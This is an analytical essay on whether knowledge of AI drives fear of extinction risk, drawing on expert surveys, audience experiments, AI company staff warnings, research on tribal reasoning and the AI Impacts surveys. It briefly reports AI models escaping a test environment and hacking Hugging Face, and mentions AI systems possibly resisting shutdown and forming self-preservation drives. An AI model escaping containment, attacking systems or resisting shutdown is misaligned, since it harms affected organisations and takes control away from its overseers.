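Academics and engineers were nearly as likely as safety researchers to expect self-preservation drives. The groups disagreed much more about whether an off-switch would work and how far away AGI is. Academics and engineers were also less dismissive than the first row suggests. Across all respondents, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. These views are compatible, because people can exaggerate a danger that still deserves attention.

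Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. "Scalable oversight" means keeping control of systems more capable than the people checking them. Among respondents who knew the term well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. People who knew more about "instrumental convergence", the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which when squared means that familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer.

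The survey's most quotable figure is also wrong as stated. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the results 21% is the share who knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. The paper's table groups together the 63% who had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. The other 37% knew at least a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it. Many respondents were also unfamiliar with standard ideas in machine learning. By the same measure, 43% were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization and 41% with Markov random fields.

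### How far the survey supports Graham

The contrast between professions depends on very few people. Field reports that 9.3% of respondents were safety researchers, which would be about ten people out of 111, but no whole number out of 111 gives 9.3%. The published career shares do fit 86 answers, eight of them from safety researchers. The safety researchers' averages are all whole numbers of sevenths, so they probably describe seven people. The averages for industry appear to describe fourteen. Changing one safety researcher's answer from 1 to 5 would raise that group's average by more than half a point. The gap on whether risks are overstated is too large for one unusual person to explain, but most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship for people who want to work on AI safety, and such people are unlikely to think the risks are overstated.

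Knowing the vocabulary may also be a sign of membership, since people may learn the terms because they already belong to a community that worries about AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined "coherent extrapolated volition", another of the four safety terms, for the idea that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Knowing the term is a fairly good sign that an expert has spent time on LessWrong. Some respondents also knew an idea without knowing its name. Although most barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, which is close to what it predicts.

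The most concerned respondents were, however, slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts than the others, and the safety researchers were the least familiar with the harder ones, such as Markov random fields. So on this evidence Graham is wrong if understanding AI means knowing how today's systems work. He may be right if it means knowing the safety literature, but his claim is then much less striking, since people seldom read about a danger they consider imaginary. It is more useful to know how worried researchers are when they have thought little about the issue, and much larger surveys have measured this.

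Self-selection could have biased the results in either direction. Field says that experts interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Experts who think AI safety is nonsense might also have replied in order to say so.

### What happens when people hear the arguments

A correlation can't show that learning the arguments makes anyone worry, so Field added an experiment. Respondents read one of four randomly assigned passages and then rated the nine statements again. The passages came from the AI researcher Stuart Russell's account of the alignment problem, a well-known warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic essay about the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Agreement shifted slightly towards concern, but Field found no significant effect. Only 87 people got that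 far, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

A public event at Harvard University produced a clearer change. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience at a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, the book's co-author, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after.

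The average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded, which probably raised both figures. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer twice. Newcomers moved the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

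The audience was not typical, since it already put the chance of catastrophe at one in two before the event. At that point, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and some of the audience may have felt they were expected to give a higher number. Soares also both gave the talk and co-wrote the study.

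The figures from before the talk bear more directly on Graham's claim. People who had read a great deal about AI risk gave about the same estimates as people who had read very little. This seems to count against the idea that knowledge produces worry, but the collider problem makes it hard to interpret. Someone who knows the subject might attend out of professional interest, while someone who knows nothing about it but still comes to a talk with that title is probably already frightened. Even if knowledge did raise concern in the wider population, this audience might not show it.

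In an older, more informal test with a less committed audience, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI*, Grace and Young (2024) asked about 500 Americans for their p(doom), showed each of them one argument and asked again. Twenty per cent raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rose by about 1.3%.

An earlier round with 40 people had the opposite result. Grace and Young had printed counterarguments below each argument, and 21 people moved down while seven moved up. Whether study leads to concern depends on what people study. AI safety reading groups cover the objections too, but usually as things to be answered.

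Grace and Young also included a dummy argument, presented as a threat to humanity, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Respondents rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, though it was among the worst at raising their estimates. The argument from expert opinion did worst. A reader suggested this was because it mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at 5%, which would have reassured anyone whose own estimate had been higher. Grace and Young call the poll small and scrappy, and people answering a quick online survey probably weren't thinking hard about the arguments.

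The strongest case for this view is about months of serious study, which none of these tests reproduces. Forecasters who spent far longer debating the arguments with worried experts didn't come to agree with the experts, but these forecasters were an unusual group.

### What company staff say

If early access to powerful models makes people worry, AI company staff would be likely to worry. In 2026, many of them said publicly that they were worried.

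On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon advance faster than people could understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing development if necessary. The letter came out days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, reported signatures from nearly a dozen firms. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures by August 2. The signers included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

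The 1,324 people who signed the letter don't necessarily expect a catastrophe. It doesn't mention extinction or call for a pause. The blogger thezvi would have liked it to be more explicit about existential risk, but thinks, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*, that this restraint let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He thought a plan would be better than a panicked reaction to a crisis.

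The signatories were a small share of the staff. On the evening of publication day, Andrew Trask compared the number of names on the letter's website with the headcounts on LinkedIn, and thezvi reproduced his count.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
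| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

Even if everyone who signed by August 2 had worked for these three companies, the share would have been only about 5%. But the headcounts presumably include salespeople and lawyers, and senior researchers signed at a much higher rate than the rest. Many employees who agree with a letter won't sign it, and others may have found it easier to sign because their chief executive had. The 4% is the share of staff who publicly supported a fairly mild request. The share who privately fear extinction could be higher or lower.

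The September warnings were about extinction. Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He had worked on making models more capable, since pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. In posts that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said that senior people spoke more calmly to the press than in private. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher and therefore part of the safety community by profession, then backed him with his own estimate of more than 10%.

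Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, had also written, hours before Coxon's posts, that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, though he wasn't sure. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Christiano has worried about this for many years, so Clark's new doubt is more informative, even though it is much weaker.

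Later that month Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, released video interviews with 12 people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. A research scientist at Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more and called that ridiculously high. According to Smartmania, Palisade acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade had so far published 12 of the 22 interviews it had recorded, and only one of the 12 people had worked at Anthropic.

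Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026) reports that in November at least 24 more people at OpenAI and Anthropic spoke anonymously to the news site Axios, saying that researchers couldn't control the most advanced models. Some also said that executives were out of touch with the danger. By Trask's headcounts, the two companies employ about 16,000 people, so 24 is fewer than one in 600. Those 24 may also not be representative, because journalists talk mainly to employees who want to talk.

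Some well-placed people inside the AI companies are very frightened, and a larger number want governments to prepare. The share of staff who put the chance of extinction at 10% or more is unknown. To find it, someone would have to survey a random sample of employees and get most of them to answer.

### Were they worried before they were hired?

One objection is that many of these people were worried before they joined AI companies, so their worry isn't evidence of what they saw there. The safety community has sent its members to these companies for years, partly through the 80,000 Hours job board. In 2024 a critic within effective altruism complained in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that the charity was still advertising ordinary engineering and IT support jobs at AI companies as handpicked ways to tackle the world's most pressing problems. A group also left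 OpenAI to create Anthropic partly because of disagreement about the danger, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*

Trask's figures fit this objection fairly well. Anthropic's staff signed at about five times the rate of Google's, although researchers at Google also work with advanced models before the public sees them. Management's positions may explain part of the difference, since Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, while Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely.

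The best reply is that some of the people who worry had jobs making AI more powerful, including Coxon, Clark and the chief scientists who signed the letter. They aren't a perfect control group, because someone who trains models may have been reading LessWrong since school. But Clark said his doubt was new, so he can't have brought it with him when he was hired. Departures like Coxon's also have the opposite effect from hiring people who are already worried, because they leave fewer worried employees. A company could learn a lot by asking employees for their p(doom)s before and after they first use a new model.

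### Is the alarm publicity?

A company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is very powerful, and Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* raises the suspicion that fear sells. The L.A. Times reports that some cynics think the leading companies want regulation that would keep out new competitors. Others suspect that calls for slower development come from a wish to cut the huge sums the companies are spending on a race none of them can win. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes this interpretation without adopting it.

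These motives are plausible for a company's official statements, but less so for an employee who resigns and accuses his former employers of gambling with people's lives. Coxon denied that it was a marketing stunt. The people in Palisade's videos also said they were sincere, but that is weak evidence because a marketer would say the same. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind gave a better answer when she said that people should distrust her because the company pays her.

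Josh Marshall's site Talking Points Memo has been scathing about the insiders' probabilities, but its *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* cautions left-leaning critics against reflexively treating every warning as a scare tactic. The timing also counts against the theory that companies invented the fear for publicity. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were making these arguments long before companies were selling chatbots, though companies may well have found the fear useful since then.

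### What staff are experts in

Sincere people with early access can still be poor judges of extinction risk. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* objects to the assumption that those who make the technology know best. In it, the linguist Emily Bender complains about how journalists decide who counts as an expert. She says they credulously report the views of industry insiders, whether enthusiastic or terrified, and put critics in a sidebar for sceptics.

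A more specific version of this objection is about how AI could kill everyone. To estimate the chance of that, you need to know how capable future models will be, what they will try to do, and how hard it is to kill everyone. The last is a question about pathogens, nuclear weapons, food supplies and governments. Talking Points Memo agrees with the AI critic Gary Marcus that most of the worried insiders know very little about those subjects. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that the threat of extinction "cannot be ruled out", but that anyone attempting it would face serious obstacles, according to the L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). One of the researchers, Michael Vermeer, says that predictions of extinction are better understood as prophecies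 than as expert forecasts, because each includes critical assumptions that nobody can test.

A worried insider would reply that a superintelligent system would find routes that RAND's researchers hadn't thought of. That may be true, but nobody learns it by training language models. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related point in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that the people who give these probabilities don't intend to mislead, but object that the numbers look like other quantitative forecasts even though no validated model or method produces them.

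Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* contrasts AI risk with a question from 1942, when scientists working towards the atomic bomb wondered whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Outsiders knew nothing about the project and couldn't have judged the danger. But Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reaction wouldn't release energy faster than the air could lose it, and another physicist could check their work. Nobody has a comparable calculation for the probability of an AI catastrophe, whether the estimate is 10% or 0.01%. Outsiders therefore have good reason to believe AI company staff about what the newest models can do, but less reason to adopt their estimates of that probability.

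## The view that dismissing the risk is just as tribal

Anyone who attributes concern about AI to people's friends and salaries has to be ready to explain dismissal the same way. A machine-learning professor who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense also has colleagues, a reputation and students to place in jobs, and most of the people she has lunch with probably agree with her.

People can believe that dismissing the risk is as tribal as worrying about it without thinking the risk is high, because their claim is about how both sides reason. Experts disagree enough to raise doubts about that reasoning. Field contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Both can read the same papers, so at least one is probably misjudging the evidence rather than missing it.

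### How identity-protective reasoning works

Identity-protective reasoning means weighing evidence to keep the beliefs that mark membership of one's group. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, used the idea to explain why Americans disagree about climate change. He starts from what an ordinary person stands to gain or lose by holding a belief.

One person's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but it can greatly affect that person's social life. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) imagine an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about global warming, and an English professor in Boston who tells her department that the scientific consensus is a hoax. Their colleagues might well shun them. Since being wrong about the climate would do them almost no personal harm, they do best to believe what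 their friends believe.

Without meaning to, people seek out and trust evidence that suits their group, and look harder for flaws in evidence that doesn't. Someone who is good with numbers and arguments will find more flaws. Education may therefore help people defend what they already believe, and the cleverest members of two opposing groups may disagree more than the other members do. Each person has acted sensibly, but the public can't agree about a danger that threatens everyone.

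### Kahan's climate survey

The 2012 study tested this account against a simpler one, that people underrate climate change because they know too little science. The simpler account closely resembles Paul Graham's claim that people who understand AI are the ones who fear it.

Kahan and his colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,540 American adults. Respondents rated the risk from climate change on a 0-to-10 scale, solved fourteen numerical problems, and answered questions about basic physics and biology and about their own values. The researchers called people "hierarchical individualists" if they were comfortable with social rank and disliked collective interference in individual choices, and "egalitarian communitarians" if they tended toward the opposite views on both.

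Values made a large difference to how people rated the risk of climate change. Hierarchical individualists gave it an average of 3.15 out of 10, and egalitarian communitarians gave it 7.4. Knowledge made very little difference, and in the opposite direction to the one the simpler account predicts. People who knew more science were slightly less worried (a correlation of −0.05), as were people who were better with numbers (−0.09).

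In the best-known result, higher combined scores for science and numeracy went with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians (0.08) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The highest-scoring respondents were therefore the most divided, and the same pattern appeared for nuclear power.

These correlations are tiny. When squared, they show that ability accounts for less than 1% of the variation in concern in one group and about 1.4% in the other, so it only slightly widened a gap that was already more than four points. A survey also can't show that anyone was using their skill to defend a group. Kahan and his colleagues called their interpretation provisional and said it needed to be tested with experiments.

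### Attempts to repeat the result

*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which participants read a small table of results from an invented study about either a skin cream or gun control. Interpreting the table took some arithmetic, and the researchers randomly varied which answer was correct. Numerate people did better than others with the skin cream, and with gun control when the correct answer suited their politics. They lost this advantage on gun control when the correct answer went against their politics.

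Other teams have struggled to reproduce this. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent success in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. The original researchers had suggested that small, unrepresentative samples might explain the failures. Stagnaro and his colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 Americans, about twice the original number, from a high-quality representative panel that one of the original researchers had agreed was suitable.

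Across five political topics, participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. But numeracy helped just as much when the answer was unwelcome. On gun control, the topic of the original experiment, this bias was 19 points in the less numerate half of participants and 2 points in the more numerate half, although the difference between the halves could be due to chance.

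This tested the experiment with the table, so it doesn't directly overturn the climate survey. The closest retest of the survey is *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, by Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres. They asked two samples of Americans about 17 contentious scientific claims and measured how analytically people thought. The table compares the two studies' correlations between ability and concern about climate change (Kahan) or belief in it (Pennycook). Kahan divided people by values and Pennycook by party.

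| Survey | Side more worried about the climate | Side less worried |
|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Pennycook and colleagues, 691 people | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| Pennycook and colleagues, 1,018 people | 0.40 | −0.16 |

The −0.04 is indistinguishable from zero, so the opposite slopes appeared in only one of the two newer samples. In that sample, 44% of people had failed at least one attention check, but excluding them barely changed the correlations. Evolution and the big bang also had opposite slopes in that sample, while none of the other 14 claims did in either sample. Across all the claims, both parties and both samples, better thinking was associated with agreement with the scientific position in 40 of 68 cases and with disagreement in only six.

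Climate change may be unusual. Drummond and Fischhoff's *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs* (2017) found that knowledgeable Americans were more divided on subjects such as stem cell research and evolution, which had become tied to political or religious identity, but not on genetically modified food. *Understanding factual belief polarization* similarly found that educated people were more divided about global warming but not about immigration. So there is decent evidence that people favour their own side, but much weaker evidence that clever people do it more.

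### Applying this to AI experts

Kahan studied the public. Experts differ from the public because their colleagues can check their work, and they can lose their reputation if they are caught in an error. This presumably helps when there is data to check. Nobody has data on how often superhuman AI destroys civilisations, so an expert can hold almost any view of extinction without a calculation proving her wrong. Her view can still embarrass her in front of her colleagues, who may think that worrying about extinction is cranky, though in some Berkeley offices they may think this of not worrying.

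Field found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned, and treated this mainly as a gap in knowledge. It could also result from group membership. A doctoral student who hears from her supervisor that the safety literature is science fiction won't read it, and will later appear in a survey as both unconcerned and unfamiliar with the terms. The same thing can happen on the other side, in safety reading groups.

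Comparing experts who know both literatures well with those who don't would help to separate these explanations. If ignorance causes the disagreement, the well-read experts should disagree with each other less than the others do, while on Kahan's account they should disagree at least as much.

The tribal explanation also covers fewer people than it seems to. Many researchers who put the risk near zero have given it little thought, because they work on medical images or translation and the subject doesn't come up. They hold a default opinion and aren't defending a group. The explanation fits best where people have publicly taken sides and know who their opponents are, as AI ethics and AI alignment researchers have.

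### The quarrel between ethics and alignment

Alignment researchers work on making AI pursue the goals people intend, while ethics researchers work on the harm it already does. The two groups had been irritating each other for years, but their quarrel became very public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, and it angered many people who worked on AI policy.

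That December, Luke Thorburn of King's College London and his co-authors described what each side accused the other of in *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023). They withheld some references to protect individuals, so readers can't check who made some of the accusations.

The ethics researchers say alignment people have been disrespectful, calling their concerns dumb or treating them as a fight over status. Some ethics researchers lost their jobs for raising concerns about harm, often at companies that now spend heavily on alignment. Ethics researchers also think alignment has taken an unfair share of money, students and access to government, which some alignment people dispute. They object to the science too, because people who warn of extinction often don't explain how AI would cause it and rely on bad analogies with nuclear weapons. And they think alignment's priorities are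 elitist. Emily Bender thinks AI would probably harm everybody else before it harmed the elites who worry about extinction.

Alignment researchers complain that critics ridicule the danger without refuting it. Critics have called their concern a fetish, a religion and fearmongering, and have dismissed language models as "spicy autocorrect" without asking what systems built on them might do. Some researchers say that raising the subject has damaged people's careers. Alignment researchers particularly resent the claim that their ideas are rooted in eugenics, and the acronym TESCREAL for the movements that Torres and Gebru criticise. They think the acronym lumps together people who believe different things. They also argue that if AI might kill everyone, working only on its present harms is like rearranging deckchairs on the *Titanic*.

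Some of the friction is about manners. Thorburn and his co-authors had heard of alignment researchers going to ethics conferences and asking people directly why they dismissed the risk of rogue AI. The researchers may have seen this as ordinary conversation, but the people they asked felt interrogated.

### Why the two camps may be a false binary

Thorburn and his co-authors think this is a real conflict between two stereotypes that describe actual researchers badly. People who agree about whether AI could cause extinction still disagree about whether machines will soon do most paid work, whether intelligence is measurable, and whether companies profit from talk of doom. People across political and demographic groups are concerned about rogue AI. Both camps also distrust technology companies and want them to be more accountable.

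They do identify one large factual disagreement. Alignment researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build autonomous systems that nobody can control, while ethics researchers think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. Most of the other disputes, including those about money and urgency, could follow from that one. If you think there is essentially no chance of losing control of AI, a billionaire's grant to prevent it looks like a waste at best. The factual disagreement could therefore have caused the anger, rather than the other way around.

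Co-authorship data gives some idea of how separate the camps are. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, and kept 6,442. Only 9.5% of these matched both lists and counted as mixed, while the rest counted as pure safety or pure ethics.

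Roytburg and Miller's headline figure is that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same camp. It would have been about 50% if people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp, so the separation is substantial. But the figure seems to include only two kinds of author. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were within their own camp, and those rates yield exactly 83.1% overall if every remaining collaboration links one camp directly to the other. (The overall figure is higher than both because a cross-camp collaboration counts against each camp separately but only once in the total.) That calculation has no separate category for authors with a mixed record, who made up 51% of the 4,564 people with at least two papers. Roytburg and Miller must have either left them out or assigned them to one of the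 camps.

So specialists rarely cross over, but about half of the regular authors aren't specialists by this measure. This supports the false-binary argument fairly well, although a couple of stray keywords could give an author a mixed record.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that the two fields depend on a few people to connect them. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the camp labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from how co-authorship works in general. The length of the paths is better evidence of distance between the camps. Only 16.9% of pairs from opposite camps can reach each other within five co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

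None of this measures hostility. Botanists and astronomers seldom write papers together either.

### Accelerationists, investors and company leaders

Other people dismiss the risk because they think AI is wonderful, which is nearly the opposite of ethics researchers' reason. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that AI will not come alive "any more than your toaster will", and compared the people warning about it to an apocalyptic cult. Later that year, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he wrote that slowing AI down would lead to preventable deaths, which he called "a form of murder". Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who helped start effective accelerationism under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, argued that the growth of intelligence follows from the laws of thermodynamics, and that attempts to restrain it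 would put power into a few hands.

The investors among them have an obvious interest in light regulation. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), a critical account of accelerationism in American politics, reports that Republican leaders tried twice to attach a measure blocking state AI regulation to bills that Congress had to pass, and failed both times. President Trump then ordered David Sacks, an AI investor and his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, to help draft a "minimally burdensome" national framework for Congress, and Andreessen Horowitz quickly released its own proposal.

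Some company leaders and prominent researchers have been just as blunt. In 2017 Mark Zuckerberg called doomsday talk about AI "pretty irresponsible". Andrew Ng, who founded Google's deep-learning team, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 he accused big technology companies of lying about the risk of extinction to bring in rules that would hurt their competitors. That same year LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC that the fears were "preposterously ridiculous".

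A researcher who has spent twenty years on what she considers useful engineering may understandably take it personally when strangers tell her that she may be helping to kill her children. She can then become suspicious of anything the other side produces. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers distrusted the questions in a survey of AI experts because the organisation behind it, AI Impacts, had received money from effective altruists. It is reasonable to check a survey's wording more carefully when its funder has a cause, but doing this only with surveys whose results you dislike is tribal.

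Still, the groups that dismiss extinction risk don't form a single tribe. Bender and Andreessen both think it is a fantasy, but they disagree about nearly everything else, including whether AI is any good. If group loyalty explains their dismissal, separate loyalties must happen to lead to the same conclusion. A simpler explanation may be that many people find the argument for extinction risk weak.

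### The case that they are right

The accelerationists' best argument is that delaying advanced AI could lead to deaths it would have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent even 1% of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean about 600,000 more deaths. The argument is serious, and people who call for a pause don't always mention it.

The argument depends, however, on the risk being very small. With about eight billion people alive, reducing the chance of extinction by one in ten thousand would save 800,000 lives on average, and a year's delay that achieved this would do more good than harm. If the whole risk is only one in a million, delay could save at most 8,000 lives on average and would do far more harm than good. Anyone who rejects delay because of the harm it would do therefore needs an independent reason to think the risk is tiny.

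LeCun compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody could have answered then, because there were no turbojets, and engineers later made them extremely reliable by building them and fixing what went wrong. He also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that people link the two because humans evolved as social animals. Critics usually reply that a system may resist being switched off just to finish its task, and that engineers could learn from jet crashes because each one killed a limited number of people.

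Andreessen also complained in 2023 that the warnings contained no testable hypothesis. This was, and largely still is, a fair criticism of predictions about extinction. It is less convincing against the claim that AI systems might act against their makers' intentions, because OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face. An accelerationist can reply that people noticed the failure, contained it and can learn from it, as with the jet failures in LeCun's analogy. A worried researcher will see it as an early and relatively harmless version of what she fears. Because both interpretations are reasonable, group loyalty can strongly influence which one people accept.

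### Does hostility shape what people believe?

Accelerationists call worried people "doomers", and ethics and alignment researchers insult each other just as harshly. Such labels show that people dislike each other, but not that the dislike formed anyone's opinion of the risk. A person might study the arguments calmly, conclude that they are silly, and only then feel contempt for people who want to halt her research because of them.

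An experiment could separate the effect of an argument from the effect of its author's camp. Researchers would give AI experts the same one-page argument that people could lose control of advanced AI, randomly attributing it to either a rationalist or a well-known critic of rationalists. They would do the same with an argument that the risk is negligible. If the experts' estimates of the risk changed by different amounts depending on the named author, the author's camp would be affecting their assessment.

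Even that result would need careful interpretation, because trusting some authors more than others can be sensible. A reader who has caught a writer exaggerating has reason to discount what she says next. The experiment would be more convincing if readers could check the argument for themselves. The tables Stagnaro and his colleagues used contained everything participants needed to work out the answer, and people still did worse when the answer was unwelcome.

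Several studies of AI resemble this design but don't swap the camps. In Grace and Young's AI Impacts poll, people read different arguments for AI risk, but the pollsters didn't vary who was supposed to have written them. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers told some participants about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republicans, to see whether partisans would excuse their own side. They also asked about a temporary ban on developing powerful AI. The experiment tests loyalty to a party accused of misusing AI, not loyalty to a camp in the argument about extinction. A registered trial, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, is due to run until November 1, 2026. Its participants reflect on a randomly chosen part of their identity, such as their economic position, before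 dividing $100 between organisations that deal with different social and economic consequences of AI.

The most suggestive evidence comes from two rounds of focus groups in July and August, in which conservatives and liberals reacted to messages about AI as they listened (Engagious, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The first message was that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

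For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants hadn't heard about. Many were horrified, and the new script persuaded conservatives as well as liberals. The comparison is rough, because the groups were small and other parts of the script had also changed. But it fits the idea that people judge a warning partly by who gives it, and that they rely on this less when they have an actual event to judge. The participants were ordinary voters with no career or public reputation at stake. AI researchers who have spent years mocking doomers, or being doomers themselves, might be much harder to persuade.

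## What AI researchers outside the safety community believe

Most AI researchers with no tie to the safety community who answer surveys think there is more than a negligible chance that AI will cause human extinction, which suggests that this fear doesn't come only from that community. In the largest series of surveys, the typical researcher who has barely thought about the subject still gives a chance of about 5%, though such an estimate may not mean much. Very few researchers name extinction as their main worry about AI.

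Field surveyed 111 experts, which is too few to show this, and some of them came from one safety fellowship. A better test needs a large sample of people who publish on machine learning, chosen without regard to their views on risk.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed authors at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% between five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Since 2022 it has also asked more directly for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

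*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 352 researchers who responded to a 2016 survey gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome. The median was the same among 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, according to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, although ChatGPT had come out and public alarm had grown between the two surveys. One possible reason is that only 73% of respondents finished the survey in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023. If unworried researchers were the most likely to quit in 2022, that year's results would have overstated how worried researchers were.

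AI Impacts ran the latest round of its survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. On the direct question about extinction or disempowerment, the median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% in 2023.

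The doubling of the median probably doesn't reflect a large change in opinion. People answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their answers. AI Impacts used three versions of the direct question, and about 47% of respondents across the three gave a probability of at least 10% in 2023, compared with 51% in 2024. That rise of four or five points was enough to move the median to 10%. It is a little more than sampling error would explain, but the response rate had also fallen by a third, and a slightly different mix of respondents could account for it.

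These answers were also 21 months old when they appeared. They predate the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings from company staff in 2026, so the 10% is not a reaction to either. The figure is also weak evidence of what researchers think at the companies that build the most advanced models. Portfolio reports that these researchers are probably under-represented, because their companies publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts gets its names.

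### Did worried people produce the 2023 result?

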